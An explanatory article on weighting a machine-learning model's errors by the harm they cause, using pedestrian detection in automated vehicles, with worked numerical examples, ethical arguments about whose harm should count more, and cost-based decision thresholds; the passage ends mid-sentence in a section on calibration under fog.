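# Weighting a Model's Errors by Who Is Harmed

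## How an average error rate decides whose harm counts

Harm weighting means counting some of a machine-learning model's errors more heavily than others, because those errors do more damage or because of who suffers the damage. The usual practice in machine learning is to count every error equally and report the average. An automated vehicle, for example, depends on a perception model, a program that uses camera images and laser-scanner readings to identify what is around the car. The consequences of its errors vary greatly. Missing a parked van may result in a bent bumper, while missing a pedestrian may result in a death.

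Road-safety bodies call the people most exposed to such mistakes vulnerable road users. These are people on the road without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. An Australian government *Fact sheet* explains that they are called vulnerable because they have little or no protection from crash forces. It also lists young children and the elderly, so frailty plays some part in the official category too. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Road traffic injuries* (2026), puts road deaths at about 1.19 million a year, more than half of them among vulnerable road users.

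### Losses, metrics and averages

During training, a loss function compares each of the model's predictions with the right answer and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce that number. Engineers then run the model on new labelled examples, called the test set, and summarize the results in a score, called the evaluation metric, which they use to compare models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) starts from the simplest loss: 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of this loss over a population is the error rate.

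Training has only a finite sample to work with, so the procedure minimises the average loss over that sample. This is empirical risk minimisation. For a model *h* and *m* examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the quantity to minimise, which written out in full is

(1/*m*) × [ L(*h*(x₁), y₁) + L(*h*(x₂), y₂) + … + L(*h*(xₘ), yₘ) ]

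where L is the loss. Every example has the same factor, 1/*m*, in front of it. L itself, as the same paper points out, yields an abstract amount of prediction error. Its unit is not injuries, or anything else that a hospital would recognise.

Equal weight per example sounds neutral, but grouping the examples by class shows what it does:

overall error rate = (vehicles' share × error rate on vehicles) + (pedestrians' share × error rate on pedestrians)

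An average error rate weights each class by its share of the data. If 95% of the objects are vehicles and 5% are pedestrians, a one-percentage-point improvement on vehicles offsets a 19-point deterioration on pedestrians. This trade-off arises only because real models make errors.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can fail to report something that is there (a miss, or false negative) or report something that is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are real. Suppose a set of street scenes contains 500 pedestrians, and a detector finds 450 of them but also reports 50 who do not exist. It has found 450 of the 500 pedestrians, and 450 of its 500 reports are correct, so its recall and precision are both 90%. But the two kinds of error have very different consequences.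 A car that misses a pedestrian may run them over, while a car that detects one who isn't there may brake hard for no reason, which is unpleasant for the people inside and sometimes dangerous for them and for whoever is following.

Several standard scores penalize misses and false alarms equally. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviews 200 papers on computer vision and language processing and finds that the metrics in frequent use were mostly insensitive to the type of error. The F1 score, for instance, which combines precision and recall, stays the same if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result that ranking models by accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the same as ranking them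 by expected harm on the assumption that both errors are equally harmful. In prostate cancer screening, that assumption treats a missed cancer, which may kill, as equal to a false alarm, which may lead to needless treatment and erectile dysfunction. The paper's survey, in which a language model sorted 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, found that accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%.

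### Two detectors

In a hypothetical test set of 9,500 vehicles and 500 pedestrians, Detector A misses 1% of the vehicles and 10% of the pedestrians. Detector B misses 2% of each. This example ignores false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 95 | 190 |
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 10 |
| All misses, counted equally | 145 | 200 |
| Total if a missed pedestrian counts five times | 345 | 240 |

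Model A has the lower average error rate, missing 1.45% of objects against 2% for B. But an engineer who chooses A on that figure gets five times as many missed pedestrians as with B. If a missed pedestrian does five times the harm of a missed vehicle, the weighted totals are 345 for A and 240 for B, which makes B clearly better.

The ranking changes at the weight *w* where 95 + 50*w* = 190 + 10*w*, which is 2.375. Choosing B means accepting 95 more missed vehicles in return for 40 fewer missed pedestrians, so B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed pedestrian is more than 2.375 times as bad as a missed vehicle. People who disagree about whether the right weight is 5 or 50 can still agree on B, though they could not count on this if the detectors' results were closer. The unweighted average sets *w* = 1, which treats the two kinds of miss as equally bad, a position hardly anyone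 would defend if asked to state it explicitly.

Changing only the test set also reverses the ranking of the same two detectors. On 5,000 vehicles and 5,000 pedestrians, A misses 550 objects and B misses 200, so B ranks higher even without weights.

Object detection benchmarks usually report mean average precision rather than a plain error rate. Each class gets a score that summarises precision and recall across the detector's confidence levels, and the benchmark reports the mean of those scores over all classes, as *EPSM* (2025), a proposal for a safety metric, explains. Averaging by class helps the pedestrians here, since the mean of the two miss rates is 5.5% for A and 2% for B. But it gives each pedestrian 19 times the weight of each vehicle only because the test set has 9,500 vehicles and 500 pedestrians. In a balanced test set, the weights would be equal. *EPSM* objects that the common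 metrics leave out the type of object and its speed. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly argues that the way they score an object's position may not reflect how dangerous it is to underestimate the side of a nearby obstacle that faces the car.

### Exposure and severity

Safety engineers have long defined risk differently from machine-learning researchers. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) compare the two definitions in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a paper from the car-parts supplier Bosch. In safety work, risk is typically how often a situation occurs (exposure) multiplied by how bad the harm is when it goes wrong (severity). Standard training accounts for exposure, because common situations fill the data, but it has no term for severity. Developers have to add that deliberately, either as weights in the loss or by showing the model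 severe cases more often than they really occur, which Abrecht and colleagues call an "adjusted exposure". Using the same word for both ideas can cause confusion, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes in a footnote that statistical risk has no relation to safety risk.

Risk is how often a situation arises multiplied by the harm it does, so a rare event can matter as much as a common one. A situation that arises once in 1,000 trips and does 1,000 units of harm carries the same risk as one that arises on every trip and does one unit. The same reasoning applies when a model confuses one class with another. Abrecht and colleagues point out that labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck, while cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, does not account for the difference.

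Rough figures show how far a group's frequency in the data can differ from its share of the harm. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper behind a widely used public driving dataset, reports an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles in each annotated frame, but people not enclosed in a vehicle make up more than half of the world's road deaths. Dividing one of these figures by the other would not give a valid weight, because the dataset comes from Boston and Singapore, the deaths come mostly from poorer countries, and the share of deaths already mixes exposure with severity.

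A single number per class is a crude measure of severity. The factor of five in the example leaves out speed, angle and position, which all affect the harm. By WHO's figures, the risk of death for a pedestrian struck by the front of a car rises 4.5 times between 50 and 65 km/h. Missing a vehicle can also cause far worse than a dent, since occupants face an 85% risk of death in a side impact between cars at 65 km/h. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that a metric computed only from predictions and correct answers cannot distinguish a missed pedestrian on the pavement from one who is crossing the road.

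In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) agree that likelihood alone is the wrong guide. When a car turns left across traffic, the likeliest future is a clear crossing, but the less likely one in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction may determine whether accelerating is defensible. They nevertheless object to multiplying probability by severity to get one score, because two futures with equal scores may leave very different room to recover. This objection seems right for a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, because it can wait or creep forward to see more. It has less force against severity weights in training, which needs a single number to minimise whatever goes into it.

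### Rarity, size of harm and the person harmed

Much of the work on neglected cases in machine learning concerns rarity, but a remedy for rarity is not necessarily a remedy for harm. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) distinguish between treating all examples as equal, which favours common cases, and treating all failures as equal, which ignores how bad each one is. They observe that a can lying in the street may be an unusual case for a self-driving car, but misclassifying it is much less serious than misclassifying a pedestrian.

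The obvious way to correct for rarity is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, though practical class-balancing methods are often milder. *Real-Aug* (2023) tabulates the distribution of labelled objects across the ten classes in the nuScenes detection task. The inverse-frequency weights for six of those classes are as follows.

| Class | Share of labelled objects | Weight, with pedestrian set to 1 |
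|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian | 20.1% | 1 |
| Traffic cone | 7.9% | 2.6 |
| Trailer | 2.4% | 8.4 |
| Construction vehicle | 1.4% | 14 |
| Bicycle | 1.1% | 19 |

Inverse-frequency weighting makes a missed traffic cone count two and a half times as much as a missed pedestrian. Bicycles get a high weight only because they are rare, and in a city full of cyclists the same rule would lower it. The weights also cancel out exposure, the one part of safety risk that ordinary training had captured, and don't account for severity.

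There is still reason to help rare classes, because models learn them badly. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) report that one detector scores 79.8 out of 100 in mean average precision on the common nuScenes classes and 9.2 on the rare ones. An older detector scored 0.1 on children and on strollers. The usual benchmark hides the failure on children by merging them into a pedestrian class that consists mostly of adults. But debris is also rare, so weighting by rarity gives it more weight along with strollers. Ma, Peri and colleagues account for some severity separately, with a diagnostic score that penalizes a detector less for mistaking a child for an adult than for missing the child.

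Rarity can still be a useful proxy for danger. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained driving policies on more than 100,000 recorded scenarios and tested them in simulation on 1,000 others. Two baseline policies, trained on evenly sampled data, collided in 16% and 14% of the tests. Sampling more heavily from moments when the recorded driver did something unusual, such as braking hard, cut the rate to 6.5%, compared with 8% when the sampling used a hand-built score of how dangerous each moment looked. This is probably because drivers brake hard and swerve mostly when something is going wrong, so a rare action is a sign of a hazard in a way that a rare object is not. However, the collision rate counts a crash with a truck the same as a crash with a cyclist, so the experiment cannot show which of them became safer.

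A harm weight multiplies an error according to the injury it is expected to cause. A pedestrian may get a high harm weight simply because an unprotected body is more easily injured. A priority weight multiplies the error further for a moral reason other than the size of the harm, for example that the pedestrian never agreed to the risk. If a pedestrian and a vehicle occupant face the same chance of the same broken leg, their harm weights are equal, and any remaining difference comes from priority weights. Someone who sets a factor of five because pedestrians are fragile, then doubles it because they are "vulnerable", may have counted the same fact twice.

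In the two-detector case, B comes out ahead without a priority weight if a missed pedestrian does more than 2.375 times the harm. If the true ratio were 2, A would still have the lower total, 195 to 210, and only a priority weight of about 1.2 or more would put B ahead. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that harms to different people always fit on one scale. That doubt applies to any set of weights, including the unweighted average, which puts everyone on the same scale and gives each error a weight of 1.

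Designers can apply a weight at four places in a driving system: the decision rule that turns the model's probabilities into a label, the training loss, the evaluation metric, and the planner. The weight has a different effect in each place. A weighted metric can show that a detector misses too many pedestrians, but reducing the misses requires changing the training or the decision rule, and a planner cannot give extra room to someone the detector missed.

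## Reasons for counting some people's harm more

The choice between Detectors A and B depended on whether a missed pedestrian is more than 2.375 times as bad as a missed vehicle, which can't be determined from the test set. Crash data can help with the medical part of the question by showing how much worse the injuries are, but the rest is moral, and philosophers disagree about it. An engineer who sees equal weights as the neutral, scientific default might try to avoid taking a side by leaving every error at a weight of 1.

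### Can error costs be neutral?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, and the reason is moral. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

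The best-known objection comes from Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey argues that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The same probability might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This reply seems only partly successful, because someone can report a rough estimate, with its margin of error, without judging it good enough for any particular use. But Jeffrey did not regard reporting probabilities as fully satisfactory either.

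Jeffrey's division of labour has an engineering counterpart, in which a model outputs a probability and a separate rule determines what to do about it. The rule still requires a value judgment, since the car must either brake or carry on. Some of the judgment also remains inside the model. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the choice of methods and data in 2000, and Karaca extends it to building classifiers in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (2021). The same training data are compatible with many different models, and developers who weight misses and false alarms differently get different models from them. In Karaca's view, measuring how well a finished model fits its test data involves no social values, though deciding whether the fit is good enough does.

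Sterkenburg points out in a footnote to *Values in Machine Learning* that the evidence doesn't force anyone to choose equal costs any more than unequal ones. Karaca describes training with equal costs as simply aiming for the highest accuracy, which could make it sound neutral, but Sterkenburg's position is more convincing where errors injure people. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, recount the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle hit in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to step in. Whatever the engineers intended, they had judged how many needless stops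 were worth accepting to avoid one missed stop.

The argument from inductive risk therefore shows that somebody always chooses how much each kind of error counts, but not how much it should count. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, uses it to help argue that values are involved throughout machine learning. One of Johnson's examples, as Sterkenburg retells it, is a program that recognises human shapes, which doesn't need to be as accurate for switching on an office light as for helping a car avoid people. Sterkenburg thinks other parts of Johnson's argument are too hasty, because developers also have reasons that concern only truth, such as choosing a network design that suits images. Harm weights also depend on facts, such as how much worse a pedestrian's injuries are, and a developer who gets that figure wrong cannot defend it by saying that all weights involve values.

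### The same harm, whoever suffers it

Utilitarians hold that an injury of a given severity is equally bad whoever suffers it. If harms also add up, and designers should minimize the expected total, then pedestrians should get a higher weight exactly to the extent that the same error injures them more. This argument supports a harm weight but no priority weight.

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* describes how a car might apply the idea in an unavoidable crash. Engineers would sort harms into perhaps five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property, and use crash data to estimate how likely each class is on every path the car could take.

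Simply adding up harms becomes a problem when many small harms are weighed against one large one. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or cause a rockslide that destroys a thousand people's parked cars without hurting anyone. Under simple addition, destroying enough cars would count as worse than damaging the arm. Kauppinen proposes leaving out claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim. A car following this rule would first minimise deaths, then serious disabilities, and so on through the less serious classes of harm. A developer who agrees would leave dented bumpers out of any total that includes broken bones, rather than give them a small weight and let them add up.

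Another objection concerns who bears the harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because doing so may be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

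Utilitarians have a good reply when the decision covers a large number of cases. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so minimising the expected number is a fairly safe way to have fewer people die. Setting a weight in a loss function is this kind of decision, since it affects every journey the fleet makes. But even if the total is lower, the harm may still be unfairly distributed.

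Harm weights can also penalise people for protecting themselves. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an example from Noah Goodall in which a car chooses to hit a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. This would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. A utilitarian can answer that the calculation should include this effect on behaviour, and that including it would favour setting weights for broad classes of road user and ignoring individual precautions.

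### Counting frailty twice

Suppose an injury model estimates that missing a pedestrian causes 5 units of injury on average, and that braking for a pedestrian who isn't there causes 1 unit to the people in the car. The harm weight for missing a pedestrian is then 5. If a developer multiplies this by a priority weight of 1.5 because pedestrians are vulnerable, the combined weight is 7.5.

Suppose a change to the detector would prevent 100 misses and cause 700 extra false alarms. With a weight of 7.5, the change looks worthwhile because it prevents 750 weighted units and causes 700. But it prevents only 500 units of actual injury, so people end up with 200 more units of injury than before. There may be a moral reason to accept that, for example that the occupants chose to ride and the pedestrians did not choose to be near the car. If the developer's only reason was that pedestrians are fragile,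 the extra injury is unjustified, because the 5 already includes their fragility.

A developer who would not favour the pedestrian in the case of the two equally likely broken legs has no grounds for the weight of 1.5.

### Trade-offs within one person and between people

Medical examples dominate the literature on weighting errors unequally, and they can mislead when applied to roads. In Karaca's cancer case, a missed tumour may delay treatment for a life-threatening disease, while a false alarm means further checks. Before the test, the same patient faces both risks. If she would rather go through twenty needless checks than have one tumour missed, a doctor who uses that ratio is following the patient's priorities. She accepts a higher risk of needless checks to reduce her risk of a missed tumour.

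When a car brakes hard for a false alarm, it jolts the passenger, but when it misses a pedestrian, it injures someone else. The number of hard stops a passenger will tolerate therefore doesn't determine what a pedestrian is owed. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that the standard method of maximising expected utility (adding up outcomes weighted by their probability) makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering another person for the same advantage. But when the risk falls on another person, somebody has to justify it to the person who loses.

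The distinction between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people is not perfectly sharp. In a screening programme, most of the people who have needless biopsies are not the people whose cancers the programme finds, though everyone in both groups could have agreed to the same gamble beforehand. Most pedestrians also travel by car at some point in their lives, so part of the trade-off on the road is within one life. For a child who walks to school along a road full of other people's cars, the trade-off is still mostly between people.

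This distinction is a problem for Karaca's view that developers should weight a model's errors according to the risks its users can tolerate. That works when the user is also the person at risk. Karaca's other main example is a bank that uses a model to approve loans and weighs its appetite for risk against its financial security. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses also loses something, but the bank's weighting leaves out that loss unless the bank chooses to include it. A car built around its owner's tolerance for risk would leave out the risk to pedestrians in the same way.

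### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. They apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's wellbeing and then add up the results. Suppose two people each have a wellbeing of 100. If one falls to 81, the square root drops from 10 to 9, a loss of 1. If the other falls to 36, it drops from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. The second person's harm is about 3.4 times as large (64 units against 19) but counts 4 times as much, so each unit of it gets about 1.2 times the weight. Someone who starts at 64 and falls to 49 loses only 15 units, but the square root again drops by 1, so this loss counts as much as the 19 units lost by the person who started at 100.

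It is hard to say who on the road is worse off. Being on foot is not in itself a misfortune, and a cyclist may be richer and healthier than a taxi passenger. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey answers by comparing wealth. Automated cars will probably be luxury goods at first, so cars that always favour their occupants would move risk from wealthier people to poorer ones. This is a rather weak reason for permanently giving pedestrians more weight, because Berkey is mainly concerned with people in ordinary cars and the argument depends on a forecast about prices. It would lose much of its force if automated rides became cheaper than owning a car.

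A more extreme version of the idea gives all the weight to whoever is worst off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing their own place in it would reason by maximin, choosing the arrangement whose worst-off members do best. The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by this rule, because anyone who did could never cross a street for fear of being hit by a car. Jeffrey similarly calls the equivalent rule in statistics "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because using it amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities.

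Defenders of Rawls can reply that he meant the principle for institutions, not single decisions. A fleet-wide design is somewhere between the two, and a numerical example can show how the objection applies to it. Suppose a million pedestrians and a million occupants face these yearly deaths under two designs.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths | 8 | 7 |
| Occupant deaths | 2 | 6 |
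| Total | 10 | 13 |

Maximin, applied to the two groups, selects Design 2 because the group at greater risk does slightly better, and it would do so even if occupant deaths averaged 6.9. A prioritarian would have to give pedestrian deaths a weight above 4 to make the same choice. Without a further reason, few people would accept four extra deaths to prevent one, so priority to the worse off seems more defensible as a moderate weight than as an absolute rule.

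### Who benefits and who agreed

Contractualists reject adding up harms across people. They look for principles that each person could accept, and compare individual complaints one at a time. On this approach, the important fact about pedestrians is that the ride endangers them, often without benefiting them or giving them a say.

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, then asks when there are strong enough reasons to override it. If it is enough for total benefits to exceed total risks, one person can be put at risk solely for another's gain. If the exposed person must always benefit personally, nobody may drive, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the people it passes. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so you may drive near me if I may drive near you. The risks can differ, as when one person lives near a factory whose goods another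 person uses, and the reverse is true somewhere else. Because such a system could benefit one class greatly and another barely at all, Hansson adds a condition of justice. In the final version, a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Ordinary traffic might meet this test for an adult who both walks and drives, but it is much less likely to for someone who never travels by car. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting the people affected by a decision into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several of these roles. A car owner on the way to work has at least two, and to some extent all three, while a pedestrian beside the road may have only the first.

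Kauppinen bases an argument about crashes on the difference in choice. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good condition, but a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or go into a ravine with Jerry. Unlike Janey, Jerry chose to travel in a way that he knew could endanger others, and he could have avoided it without unreasonable burden. The programmer has no special duty to either of them, so Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default direct the larger share of the risk towards Jerry. The argument relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualist idea that people have a weaker complaint about a risk if they had a real opportunity to avoid it.

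Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame, but that his argument never relied on blame. Somebody has to bear the harm from Jerry's choice, and it is fairer that he should. Since Jerry was careful, his responsibility is slight, and Kauppinen suggests that the car might use a lottery that puts him at risk four times out of five and Janey once. A priority weight cannot reproduce that result. If both would suffer the same harm, any weight above 1 for Janey, whether 1.1 or 100, sends the car into the ravine every time. Weights can reflect small differences in responsibility only when the harms are unequal or the car can shift risk by degrees, for instance by leaving a cyclist more room.

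The argument from choice also applies unevenly. A child in the back seat did not choose the journey, and a patient on the way to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative, which would remove the responsibility under Kauppinen's conditions. Among bystanders, a person who crosses a busy road has accepted some risk that a sunbather has not. Hansson doubts that consent works as a general test, because anyone could veto anyone else's driving if everyone had to actually agree, and because theorists have not shown what people with different attitudes to risk would agree to hypothetically. Most riders have still chosen the risk in a way that most bystanders have not, but these doubts make it hard to express that difference as a number, and the contractualist sources do not offer one.

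### Dependence on the maker

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) gives a different reason for special duties. Parents have duties to their children, and doctors to their patients, because the children and patients are vulnerable to what the parents and doctors do. The duty to protect someone is stronger the more one's choices can affect that person's interests. A pedestrian in front of an automated car depends heavily on decisions that its developers made months earlier. This dependence is different from frailty. An athlete and an elderly man may depend equally on the car's pedestrian detector, even though a collision would injure the elderly man more. A weight based on dependence therefore need not count frailty a second time.

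However, the occupants also depend on the developers, perhaps more completely, since they are in a fast-moving car they may be unable to control. Goodin's principle therefore creates duties to both groups, and only a difference in how much they depend on the developers could justify weighting their harm differently. The best reply is that occupants have other protection, including seat belts, a contract with the company and the option of buying another car, while pedestrians have no such relationship with the maker.

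The principle works better as a reason against making pedestrians responsible for the car's failures. Borenstein and colleagues criticise both industry figures who advise pedestrians to adapt to automated vehicles and proposals that cyclists carry electronic beacons so that cars can detect them. Beacons might well save lives, but if developers come to rely on them, a cyclist who forgets or can't afford one could be in more danger than before.

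### When the pedestrian is at fault

If responsibility for a risk can count against the rider, it can count against a pedestrian too. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Minimising deaths would mean hitting the man, which Kauppinen thinks would be wrong because the students recklessly created the danger and the man did not. The students have a weaker claim than the man to be spared the risk, though they do not deserve to die.

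Kauppinen then supposes instead that the three are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road that they reasonably believe is closed to traffic. They cause the same danger in the same way but aren't responsible for it, so their claims are as strong as the other man's and the driver should save the greater number. The two cases differ in what the three knew and what else they could have done. People running from an attacker would also be excused.

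The main practical objection to weighting by fault is that fault is hard for a car to judge. A camera can show that someone is crossing against a red light, but not whether they are drunk, deaf, confused by a temporary sign or seven years old. Kauppinen accepts that cars of the near future will not be able to make such judgments, and considers two compromises. One is to tolerate some unjust outcomes in return for fewer injuries overall, and the other is to have humans drive where these judgments matter most.

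Neither compromise gives a developer a reason to put less weight on missing a pedestrian who is breaking a rule. The car has to detect people before it can take their conduct into account. If training gave less weight to people outside marked crossings, the detector would probably get worse at finding the lost runners and the seven-year-old as well as the reckless students. Fault could at most affect what the planner does after detection, in the rare case where it must choose between people.

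### The occupant's side

The strongest case for favouring a car's occupants combines loyalty with consequences. Passengers pay for the product and trust the manufacturer with their lives, and companies normally have duties to customers that they don't have to strangers. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, then Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance systems, gave a reason based on certainty. He said that if a company knows it can save one person, it should "save the one in the car". Borenstein and colleagues, who quote him, point out that a car can collect data about its passengers more easily than about people outside, and they object to using that imbalance as a reason to put passengers first. A company that put passengers first for that reason could keep improving their protection and neglect the safety of everyone else.

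A duty to customers also has limits. A bodyguard may take a bullet for a client but may not push a bystander in front of one. Kauppinen makes a related point about car owners who want settings that guarantee their own survival. It may be too demanding to require people to accept almost certain death for a stranger, but it is far less demanding to ask them to accept a tiny extra chance of dying when they buy the car.

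Berkey's example of a cliff road shows how extreme a strict preference for occupants could be. A bus with 31 people on board has swerved into the path of an automated car with one occupant. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall, its occupant has a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane therefore leads to about 28 expected deaths, compared with 0.1 for steering into the wall. Leaving aside injuries and the small chance that the bus crashes anyway, the car should stay in its lane only if its occupant's life counts roughly 280 times as much as each of the others.

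The argument from consequences is harder to dismiss. Berkey cites a survey of US residents in which most preferred to buy cars that put occupants first. If even-handed cars sell poorly and people keep driving themselves, which is more dangerous, even-handedness could lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. A full switch to even-handed automated cars would reduce this to 50, and a full switch to occupant-first cars would reduce it to 55. If deaths fall in proportion to uptake and 40% of people buy the even-handed car, 80 people die each year. The occupant-first car leads to fewer deaths than that only if more than about 44% of people buy it.

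These figures are invented, and the argument depends entirely on the real ones. It also supports favouring occupants only to increase sales, so it would fail if subsidies, insurance discounts or legal requirements could increase them as much. Even if the total were lower, a contractualist would ask why pedestrians should accept extra danger to make a product more attractive to somebody else. Berkey thinks each company is obliged not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one company does so, the others are probably permitted to follow. That is a good reason for a common rule, since an obligation that ends when a single competitor ignores it gives pedestrians little protection.

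### Refusing to weigh lives

Some people reject any weighting of harm by person. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Kauppinen quotes, hold that no benefit to others, however large, can justify violating a person's fundamental rights. If the worth of one life can't be compared with another's, then it is wrong to give one person a weight of 5 and another a weight of 1, or any other weights.

Taken strictly, this would rule out all traffic, because every car journey carries some chance of killing somebody. Hansson considers letting rights lapse below a certain probability, but finds no principled place to set the limit. As Robert Nozick observed, the same tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so it has no practice of ignoring small violations.

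A developer can more easily defend a narrower refusal, which rules out ranking people by age, sex or social standing but still recognises that a given impact injures an unprotected person more. The harm weight then measures the harm an error causes, not the worth of the person harmed. On this reading the refusal limits only what may go into a priority weight, although a very detailed injury model could bring age back into the harm weight, because older people are more easily injured.

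Someone who trains a model cannot avoid choosing weights. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers arguing about how much of the training data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants half the data to show them, because the car must do the right thing when lives are at stake. The other wants none, because these accidents are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more such accidents. Both may be trying to save as many lives as possible. If the second programmer is right, the best available car might, in rare situations, hit five people when it could have hit one. Even leaving out all accident data helps determine whom the car hits when an accident is unavoidable.

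## Choosing a label by its expected cost

The easiest place to apply a harm weight is after training, in the rule that turns a model's probabilities into labels. This leaves the model unchanged. The model returns the probability that each object is a pedestrian, and the rule sets how high that probability must be before the car treats the object as one.

### The rule for two classes

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard form of the rule. It starts from a cost matrix, a table of the cost of predicting each class when another is true. A pedestrian detector can make only two kinds of mistake, a false alarm (cost c_FP) and a miss (cost c_FN).

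| | Nobody there | Pedestrian there |
|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | c_FN |
| Report a pedestrian | c_FP | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is there. Reporting one is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Reporting nothing has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. The car should report a pedestrian when the first cost is no greater than the second:

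(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a developer only has to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, not how bad a death is in absolute units.

| How many times worse a miss is | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

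Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that a shape by the kerb is a person, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, reporting a person has an expected cost of 0.8 and reporting nothing has an expected cost of 2. The car should therefore act as if someone is there, even though probably nobody is. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, and Elkan points out that the resulting classifiers implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to counting a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad.

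### Calibrated probabilities

The threshold gives the intended trade-off only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about one in ten objects given a 10% chance of being a pedestrian should be a pedestrian.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They take an existing object detector, which proposes boxes around possible objects, and train a second model to estimate the probability that each box contains a real object. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the system keeps a box if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is Elkan's formula with c_FP set to 1 and c_FN to λ. On ordinary road images, the average calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. But in photographs of real fog, 17% of the boxes with estimated probabilities near 9.1%, the threshold for λ = 10, contained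 real objects.

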